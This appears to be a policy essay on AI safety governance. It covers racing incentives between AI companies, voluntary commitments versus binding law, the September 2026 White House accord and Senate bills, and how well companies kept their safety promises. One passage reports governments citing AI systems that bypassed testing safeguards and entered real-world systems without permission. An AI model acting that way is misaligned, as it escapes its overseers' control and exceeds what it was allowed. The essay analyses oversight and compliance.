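*Racing to the precipice* finds that information can also increase the risk of disaster, a result its abstract presents as surprising. If two teams with full enmity know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67. A team has less reason to cut its safety to almost nothing when it cannot tell how close the race is. Companies that promise to share information should therefore be careful about what they share,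 because news of a rival's progress could speed up the race, while a method for detecting dangerous behaviour could help everyone.

The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It has one race, one winner and no regulator, and customers have no influence on safety. It also assumes that every precaution slows a company down, although some safety work makes a product more useful. A disaster in the model ruins the winner too, which gives the companies more reason to be careful than they have in the two-company table, but they still take large risks.

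Neither model depends on companies being wicked, so changing their circumstances may do more good than appealing to their conscience. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five conditions that make cooperation easier, and all five fit the two-company game. One is trust that the rival will also be careful. The other four are payoffs above 3 when both companies are careful, above 1 for a company that is careful alone, below 4 for a company that races alone, and below 2 when both race.

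Joint safety research, for instance, could lower the cost of safety work and so raise what a careful company earns even when its rival races. Lowering the payoff from mutual racing is less simple. If both companies would earn 0 by racing, a company whose rival is determined to race would rather hold back and earn 1. But each company would then have a reason to look determined to race, hoping the other would hold back.

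### Why good compliance proves little

If companies kept most of their promises, that would seem to refute the argument. Downs and colleagues addressed a similar inference about treaties. Other scholars had observed that states usually comply with their agreements despite little enforcement. These scholars concluded that the remedy for noncompliance was better management, such as clearer rules or help for governments that struggled to carry them out, and that penalties were largely irrelevant.

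Downs and colleagues largely accepted that states comply with treaties despite little enforcement, but they rejected the conclusion that penalties are unnecessary. States can keep costly obligations out of a treaty, so existing treaties are a biased sample. A treaty that required real sacrifice might still need penalties.

Companies can raise their compliance rate by promising things they already do. If nine of ten promises describe the signatories' existing practices and the tenth would require them to give up a major launch, they can break the tenth and still reach 90 percent compliance without any enforcement. An observer who looked only at that figure might conclude that promises work well without penalties, even though the signatories broke the only promise that required a sacrifice.

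Soon after the Seoul summit, Csernatoni (2024) warned in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that without enforcement, companies may "pick and choose which guidelines to follow". The Seoul text gives them unusual room to do this, because each signatory sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. Csernatoni accepted, though, that voluntary commitments play a crucial role while the technology is new.

The selection argument explains why high compliance is poor evidence that a promise changed a company's behavior, but it does not prove that the promise had no effect. A company may promise only what it already does and later find the practice awkward to abandon, because journalists and employees can quote the promise back at it. The argument is also weaker for terms that a government or a rival pressed on a reluctant signatory, since the company did not choose those freely.

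### Company leaders who ask for binding rules

Some leaders of AI companies now make the incentive argument themselves. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first, embedded evaluators, on its own. The second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, would require frontier companies across the democratic world to cooperate. Amodei added that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

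This division fits the two-company game fairly well. A company can afford to adopt a measure alone if it costs little or makes its other promises more believable. It needs the others to join in before it slows its main product. Amodei still believes in the race to the top, so he does not regard voluntary action as useless, but he does not think it is enough. In his November essay he warned that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, even if most of the others behaved safely, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The essay sets out five principles for legislation:

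1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a public release, and even training or use inside the company, but only through a well-defined administrative process.
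3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit such evaluators, as Anthropic has already agreed to do.
4. **A speed limit.** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. The waiting period before a new model may help build its successors is one way to do this.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

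Each principle changes some part of the two-company game. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators make it easier to catch a company that races, and the power to block a model allows a penalty that the company cannot escape by going bankrupt. The speed limit and the pacing rule reduce what a company can gain by racing, although a regulator would need a way to measure how fast capabilities were advancing.

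Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. He argues that neither liability nor regulation is sufficient alone. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, agrees that liability is vital but says that on its own "the incentives do not line up". One reason is that a company would go bankrupt if a catastrophe caused more damage than it could pay for. Another is that a lawsuit comes after the harm, when a competitor may already have gained everything it wanted from racing.

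Anthropic supported state laws that make companies publicly describe their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, Axios reported.

By July, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also published plans for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three men wanted independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it, but disagreed about the US government's role. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's September plan.

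These companies still sign voluntary texts. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Companies can consistently sign such a text while asking for a law, but if their own argument is right, their signatures should offer little reassurance.

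The argument also has academic support in Rost (2026), *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the American regulator's control of medical devices. Rost considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest of the six designs, but also the one that operates for the most capable systems. The medical regulator, by contrast, can recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it. Rost warns that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. The paper's description of frontier governance is also a little too bleak, because California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

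### The governments' call of September 2026

On September 21, 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a joint appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission, and they left it open for others to join. A day later, Stanciuc (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) counted 21 countries.

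The signatories mention AI systems that recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

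They call on companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators. They do not say that governments will require the tests by law, although news reports understandably described this as a call for mandatory testing. A company could make testing compulsory in its own policy and later remove the requirement. The call is itself soft law, so it does not oblige any signatory to pass a law.

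The list of signatories is also a weakness. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in Le Monde Informatique, reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea had not signed when the call came out, though it notes that not signing is different from opposing the idea. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Germany or Canada could require tests before a model goes on sale in its own market, but would find it much harder to control what a company in San Francisco does with an unreleased model.

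The call shows that support for compulsory checks has spread well beyond a few campaigners. It is weaker evidence that governments are ready to impose them, particularly where the checks might slow their own companies in a race with another country.

### Do incumbents want rules that burden their rivals?

A company that asks for regulation may have something to gain from it. Suppose every developer must spend $50 million a year on tests and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half for one with $100 million. Customers might end up with fewer choices and no more safety. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", which means bending the rules to serve itself.

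Karpf makes a related objection. He agrees that regulation shapes incentives and thinks the present race is likely to lead to the worst possible outcomes, but he points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow. If every developer had to slow down equally, Anthropic would stay in front. Amodei also asks for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both measures have a security rationale, and both would protect Anthropic's lead by hurting its competitors.

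Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. A large company looking for protection would normally want a single federal law that pre-empted stricter state rules and shielded compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei opposes the shield and says that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also favours exempting firms below a certain revenue, which would spare the smallest competitors but do little for a large company trying to catch up. If the government could block training inside a company, the leading company would have the most to lose, since its models would probably be the first to raise new dangers.

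The incentive argument can hold even if companies ask for binding rules out of self-interest. In the two-company game, a selfish company would ask for a binding rule because making both companies careful would raise its profit from 2 to 3. That motive would not make the rule a bad one, but it would be a good reason for a legislature to consult people who own no shares in the leading company before deciding how fast its competitors may develop AI.

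## The case for voluntary rules backed by the threat of law

A legislature can influence companies before it passes a law, because they may act voluntarily to avoid stricter legal requirements. Supporters of this middle position accept that a promise changes little if a company can ignore it without consequences. They argue that promises work much better when companies expect a law to follow if voluntary action fails.

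### A bargain under threat

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled this situation for polluters and their regulator. Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 30 percent chance of passing. Doing nothing would cost the firm 30 on average, so it gains from any voluntary effort that removes the threat for less than 30.

The regulator has to prefer the deal too. Suppose it cares only about how much safety it gets, the law would require 10 units, and the cost of safety is the square of the number of units. If the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, waiting gives the regulator 3 units on average and costs the firm 30 on average, enough to provide about 5.5 units. Both sides do better with any promise between 3 and 5.5 units than by waiting, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining skill. If the chance of a law rises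 to 60 percent, the range moves up to between 6 and about 7.7 units.

Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm a mutually beneficial deal always exists, and that a higher chance of legislation generally produces more voluntary effort. With several firms a deal is harder to reach, because each would like the others to do the work. Suppose ten firms each expect to lose 30 from a bill, and the legislature will drop it if any five of them spend 20 each. Every firm would rather be one of the five that spend nothing. But once exactly five have volunteered, none of them gains by leaving, since it would save 20 but again face an expected loss of 30. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, similarly found that some firms have a reason to take part even though others free-ride, using a model where the government threatens an emissions tax.

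AI companies fit this model less well than polluters do. An AI developer that stays out of an agreement saves money, as a polluter would, but it may also overtake the companies that joined. Voluntary agreements also appeal to economists partly because they can cost less than a law, since each firm can choose its own method. The opposite may be true of anything that slows a developer down, because a company loses much less by waiting when a law makes its rivals wait too. The threat of a law should therefore be more likely to produce reports, tests and monitoring than delays.

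### Penalties in reserve

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the threat is a law that does not exist yet. In a 1992 book, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite asked when regulators should use legal powers they already have, and proposed an "enforcement pyramid". As *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes it, the regulator starts at the base by explaining a rule and trying to persuade the company to follow it. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and then to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence.

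Regulators start with persuasion because it is cheap, and because punishment tends to annoy managers who were willing to obey. But a regulator that can only persuade is easy to exploit. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that companies cooperate with persuasion when they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5 percent. Punishing a few companies can therefore help keep many others compliant, by assuring them that their rivals will not get away with cheating.

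The pyramid suits a fast-moving technology, for which detailed rules soon go out of date, but it is less suited to catastrophic risks. A regulator that begins with persuasion needs time to discover that persuasion has failed, and a single dangerous training run might cause a catastrophe before then. For the worst dangers, the regulator would need the power to start near the top of the pyramid.

American federal policy on frontier AI has voluntary commitments but few stronger measures to use when they fail. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026 accepted no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump, who used the phrase "morally binding", also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but none of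 them licenses AI models. Companies do face other legal threats. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Still, if a company ignores the White House, the next step is usually a new statute, which needs the votes of hundreds of legislators who have other priorities.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary agreements in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made industries more willing to regulate themselves. But in intermodal transport, where containers move between ships, trains and lorries, a sudden, credible threat of European legislation was counterproductive for the industry's self-regulation.

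### Doing just enough to stop a law

Companies that volunteer in order to avoid a law have no reason to do more than it takes to stop one. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that because campaigning for a law takes time and money, companies can forestall a campaign by improving enough that it is no longer worth the trouble. They also found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. That fits their theory, but membership may also reflect pressure from customers and employees.

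Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, give a simple version of the argument. An industry first decides how much to do voluntarily. An advocacy group then decides whether to campaign for a law, and if it does, the law passes with a fixed probability. Suppose, as before, that the law would require 10 units of safety and cost the industry 100. Suppose also that a campaign costs the group as much as one unit of safety is worth to it.

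If the industry has already provided V units, a law would add 10 − V. A campaign that succeeds with probability p therefore gains the group p × (10 − V) extra units on average. The group won't campaign if that is 1 or less, so the industry must provide at least 10 − 1/p units to prevent a campaign. The industry will do so only if this costs less than the law would cost on average.

| Chance that the law passes | Units needed to stop a campaign | Cost of those units | Average cost of facing the law | What the industry does |
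|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | Volunteers |
| 30% | 6.7 | 44 | 30 | Nothing |
| 50% | 8.0 | 64 | 50 | Nothing |
| 80% | 8.75 | 77 | 80 | Volunteers |

When a law is unlikely, a small voluntary effort by the industry is enough to discourage campaigners. At the probabilities in the middle of the table, campaigners would demand so much that the industry prefers to risk the law. When the law is 80 percent likely, the industry expects to bear the law's costs anyway, so it voluntarily does nearly everything the law would require and saves a little. Making a law more likely can therefore reduce voluntary action, contrary to the usual view, which Lyon and Maxwell set out to question.

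The 30 percent chance leads to a deal in the first model but not in the second. A regulator in the first model loses the firm's offer by rejecting it, whereas in the second the industry has already made its improvements, so campaigners can keep them and still demand a law. AI pledges resemble the second model in one respect, because a company's signature does not stop a legislature from acting.

Lyon and Maxwell assume that the industry cannot undo its voluntary investment. This is reasonable for a factory that has installed a filter, but an AI company must pay for safety tests again with every new model, and it can stop testing once the threat of legislation has passed.

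That possibility largely decides whether the public gains. With an 80 percent chance of success, a campaign would bring the group an average of 8 units, or 7 after its cost, so the industry's offer of 8.75 units is better. But suppose the industry might break its promise after the bill fails and provide nothing. The offer is then worth more than 7 units only if the industry is more than 80 percent likely to keep its promise. At a 15 percent chance of a law, the same calculation gives a threshold of 15 percent. In this model, campaigners gain by dropping their campaign only if the industry is more likely to keep its promise than the legislature was to pass the law.

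A promise is therefore good for the public when a law was unlikely, but risky when one was close. Campaigners can make a promise better for the public if they can detect a breach and quickly restart their campaign. The public can also lose if legislators treat a promise about one danger as a reason to drop a bill that covers several.

Companies can also lobby to reduce the chance of a law. In the first example, lobbying that cuts the chance from 30 to 10 percent saves the firm 20 and lowers the most it would spend on voluntary safety from 30 to 10. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby and still finds that a beneficial agreement emerges. Voluntary agreements can therefore still be worthwhile when companies lobby, though lobbying makes a company's promise harder to interpret.

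Lyon and Maxwell show that an industry unsure how easily its opponents can campaign may take extra voluntary steps as a precaution. They offer this as an explanation for why some American companies cut greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. AI companies have a similar reason for caution, since one accident could change the politics within days. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the November election, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

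### How safety frameworks entered the law

Voluntary action can also make a law easier to write, and safety frameworks are the best example in AI. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and has since matched passages from twelve companies' frameworks to clauses in California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

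The frameworks, the EU code and SB 53 treat thresholds similarly. Nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The EU code asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 also allows thresholds with several tiers.

Similar wording does not prove that lawmakers copied the companies. They could have taken the idea from the Seoul text or from outside experts who also advised the companies. But the Seoul text called for documents that several companies were already publishing, so an idea taken from it would still have originated in voluntary practice. Lawmakers probably at least learned from the frameworks what they could reasonably ask for.

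A legal requirement can also reach companies that did less voluntarily. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have published frameworks without capability thresholds, so a law requiring thresholds would oblige these companies to add them wherever it applied. Braithwaite describes the same process in other industries, where leaders raise the standard of self-regulation and then pull the laggards up.

The frameworks did not prevent binding rules in California or Europe, which counts against the strongest form of the forestalling argument. They may still have made the rules milder. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that companies sometimes act voluntarily to influence future regulation, and a company that writes the first version of a policy has a good chance of succeeding. SB 53, like the Seoul commitments, lets each developer choose its own thresholds. A legislature with no frameworks to build on might have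 demanded more, but it might also have taken years longer or passed nothing.

### The accord and the Senate bill of September 29, 2026

In Washington, the threat of a federal law grew and then faded within three weeks. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The next day, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators wanted the draft to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

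*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 there was little chance left of passing a law before the midterm elections. On September 29, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

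Later that day Trump had lunch with the heads of leading technology companies, and the White House released the Joint Commitment. On the Senate floor, meanwhile, the Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a separate bill, but Cruz objected. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

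A bill can pass by unanimous consent only if no senator objects, so Cruz's objection was enough to block it. The episode does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

The companies signed the accord on the same day that the Senate set aside AI legislation, but the timing does not show that the accord forestalled a law. Cruz and Klobuchar's talks had already stalled, so the accord's public announcement cannot have caused that. According to Roll Call, Cruz objected to Warner's bill because he thought it gave too much power to the new board and the Commerce Department, wanted a role for independent judges, and said that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. None of these reasons depends on the accord, and Cruz and the administration had favoured overriding state AI laws for two years.

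However, the timing does not rule out that the companies weakened support for the bills. They must have known about the accord before the public did, and some senators might have too. An expected promise can weaken support for a law as much as a published one. The companies might also have lobbied against the bills while negotiating the accord.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's response is better evidence than the timing that the accord helped forestall legislation. After the White House lunch, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal controls but did not commit to any legislation, which suggests how a promise might help to stop a law. Yet Johnson had other reasons for holding back, including that consensus in Congress was "elusive", and Trump opposed federal legislation anyway. The accord may simply have given Johnson something to cite when explaining his position.

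It also did not silence the people who wanted a law. Schatz asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders. In a newspaper article published the same day, Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

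The threat of a law may also have helped produce the accord, depending on when the companies agreed to its main points. A bill seemed close around September 10, but two weeks later the threat had faded and the companies could promise less. The July break-in and the incidents that followed could also have pushed the White House and the Senate to act at the same time, without either causing the other to act.

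Lobbying disclosures could help separate these explanations, but probably only a little. American lobbyists must report every quarter which issues and bills they worked on and roughly how much they spent, but not whether they supported or opposed a bill. Warner's bill had no number when Cruz blocked it, so a search of the disclosures by bill number would miss it. Drafts of the accord and messages between the companies and Senate offices would be more useful, because they could show when the companies agreed to the terms and whether anyone offered the accord as a substitute for a law.

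The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". If the signatories later support a bill that makes their promises binding, the accord will look more like a step towards law. The case that it forestalls law will be much stronger if they oppose such a bill on the grounds that the accord already covers the problem.

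## Do companies do what they promised?

The companies that signed the September 2026 accord have had little time to carry out their promises. The sixteen signatories of the White House commitments have all had at least two years, and Wang and colleagues scored each on what it had disclosed by December 31, 2024.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the White House text, and scored every company on each one, for a total of 480 scores. They accepted only evidence that a company had published about itself, so press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on all the indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it sounds. All four researchers then settled the disagreements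 together.

On average, the companies met 53.3 percent of the indicators. This figure comes from the paper's results section; in the abstracts of different versions, Wang and colleagues give 52, 53 and 54 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent, and Apple came last with four, or 13 percent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each met at least two-thirds, and no other company got above 53 percent. The averages also differ a lot between commitments:

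| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and similar labels | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Automatic passes raise some of these figures. Eight of the sixteen companies did not make models that produce audio or images, so Wang and colleagues gave them full marks for watermarking. Palantir also passed all three indicators on weight security because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without these 35 automatic passes, the overall average would be just under 50 percent.

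The two figures for weight security also differ because of Palantir. The abstract gives 17 percent, counting Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed tables include its automatic passes and give 23 percent. By either count, no company that had frontier weights to protect met all three indicators.

### Scoring one indicator

The White House text includes a commitment to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". OpenAI passed this indicator because it had described AccessManager, a service that controls employees' access to sensitive resources, including weights. Cohere had stated that only employees who need its cloud infrastructure for their role can access it, but it failed because Wang and colleagues did not accept that securing the cloud is the same as securing the weights. Anthropic failed too, because its safety framework mentioned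 access management tools without tying them specifically to weights.

Google passed on the grounds that it gives access only to necessary personnel for business purposes. The published justification does not mention weights, so it is hard to see why Google's statement was good enough and Cohere's was not. All four companies may well restrict access in much the same way, since the weights are among the most valuable things they own, and their scores differ because they described their security differently.

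### Disclosure and conduct

A company that guards its weights but says nothing gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Only the public reporting commitment required companies to disclose what they were doing, so the 11 zeros on weight security don't show that 11 companies broke their promises. Companies also have a fair reason to keep quiet, because details of a defence can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators. The others could therefore probably disclose something without much risk.

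Companies also lost points under the same rule in less sensitive areas. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but failed the indicator because it had not made clear that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

Scoring companies on what they publish can also give them too much credit. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues rewarded constructive steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect, because the White House text included no method for weighing the two.

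OpenAI's full marks for rewarding people who report flaws are more doubtful. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The promise to reward people who report flaws was so vague that even these programmes arguably satisfied it.

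A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well a company did the work. A company that spends a week on red-teaming can get the same point as one that spends three months. According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower said.

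The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so the two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Apple's last place is a little less damning because it signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

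The gap is even wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and the other companies. The six members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The forum publishes technical advice that may help its members keep their commitments. But the members include the richest and most closely watched developers, which would probably have scored well anyway.

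### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check. METR listed twelve frameworks in early 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signatories were on the list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. The other two frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined later.

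IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. METR found no framework from Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI or MiniMax.

In December 2025 METR still counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework, the same number as early in the year. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had not published a full framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Nor had Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul text.

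Counting published documents overstates compliance when some of them are incomplete. Days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to keep part of the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents.

Of the twelve documents METR compared, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six (those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) do both and also set capability thresholds. The Seoul text includes all three, so on a strict reading only six of the twenty signatories had put the central promise in writing, and four of those six have since weakened it.

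### Publishing a framework and following it

Outsiders may not be able to tell from a published framework what the company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

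Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the other industries have had decades of practice. But they calculate that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve already follows on each criterion. A lack of known methods therefore does not fully explain the low scores. The gap is widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best existing practices would together score 75 percent but the median company scores 20. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

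The frameworks' wording also gives companies a lot of discretion. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without measurable criteria. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

Even a firm rule is hard to check. In its framework, as METR quotes it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. To judge whether OpenAI kept this promise, outsiders would need to know how thoroughly it tested the model, what it found, which safeguards it added and whether they were good enough. OpenAI controls most of that information. Its training pause in August 2026 is a rare public case of a company stopping work that its framework did not allow, and even then the public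 had to rely on OpenAI's account for much of what happened.

Some frameworks do not connect the tests to any decision. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI could therefore run every test in its framework, find a dangerous capability and release the model without breaking a stated rule. In the previous edition of the institute's index, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers had already described a "persistent gap" across the industry between published frameworks and actual safety practices.

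### Scores over time

A single score does not tell us whether companies are getting better. For the latest index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using American school grades from A+ to F. The Future of Life Institute compares the results with those of winter 2025:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
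| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Four of the eight companies in both editions fell, three stayed level and only Meta rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

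The big American developers other than xAI seem to have better-documented safety practices than they had in 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's first index, published that year, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all improved since then, though small differences between editions mean little because the institute has changed its indicators.

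The latest fall could also be partly due to the method. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and both could lower a company's grade even if it kept its promises as well as before. The seven experts, one of them new, also chose their own weights for the indicators.

The grades cover much more than promises. They include performance on safety benchmarks, plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities, and whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which only five of the nine did. A company can also gain credit by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. No company promised the White House that it would sign such a call, and many sensible people would refuse to. A company could therefore get an F without breaking its word. A good grade doesn't prove that a company kept its promises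 either, because the institute could not verify company claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose. It scores them on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal what they pay the workers who prepare their data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten developers averaged 37 points in October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025.

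The rise and the fall are both hard to interpret. In 2024 the researchers kept the same 100 indicators, but they invited developers to submit reports instead of relying on their own searches, so some of the apparent progress may have come from better information gathering. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that in 2025 they added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time.

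The four new companies cannot explain the whole fall in the average from 58 to 40. Thirteen companies averaging 40 have about 520 points in total. If the nine returning companies had still averaged 58, they would have had 522 points, so the four newcomers would have had to score about zero. The nine may not have averaged exactly 58 in 2024, because that average included five developers that later dropped out, but their average would need to have been much lower to change the conclusion.

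Individual companies' scores also fell steeply, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) lists Mistral among six companies for which the researchers had to write the report themselves, so part of its fall may reflect less cooperation. Meta's score fell by almost half even though it submitted its own report.

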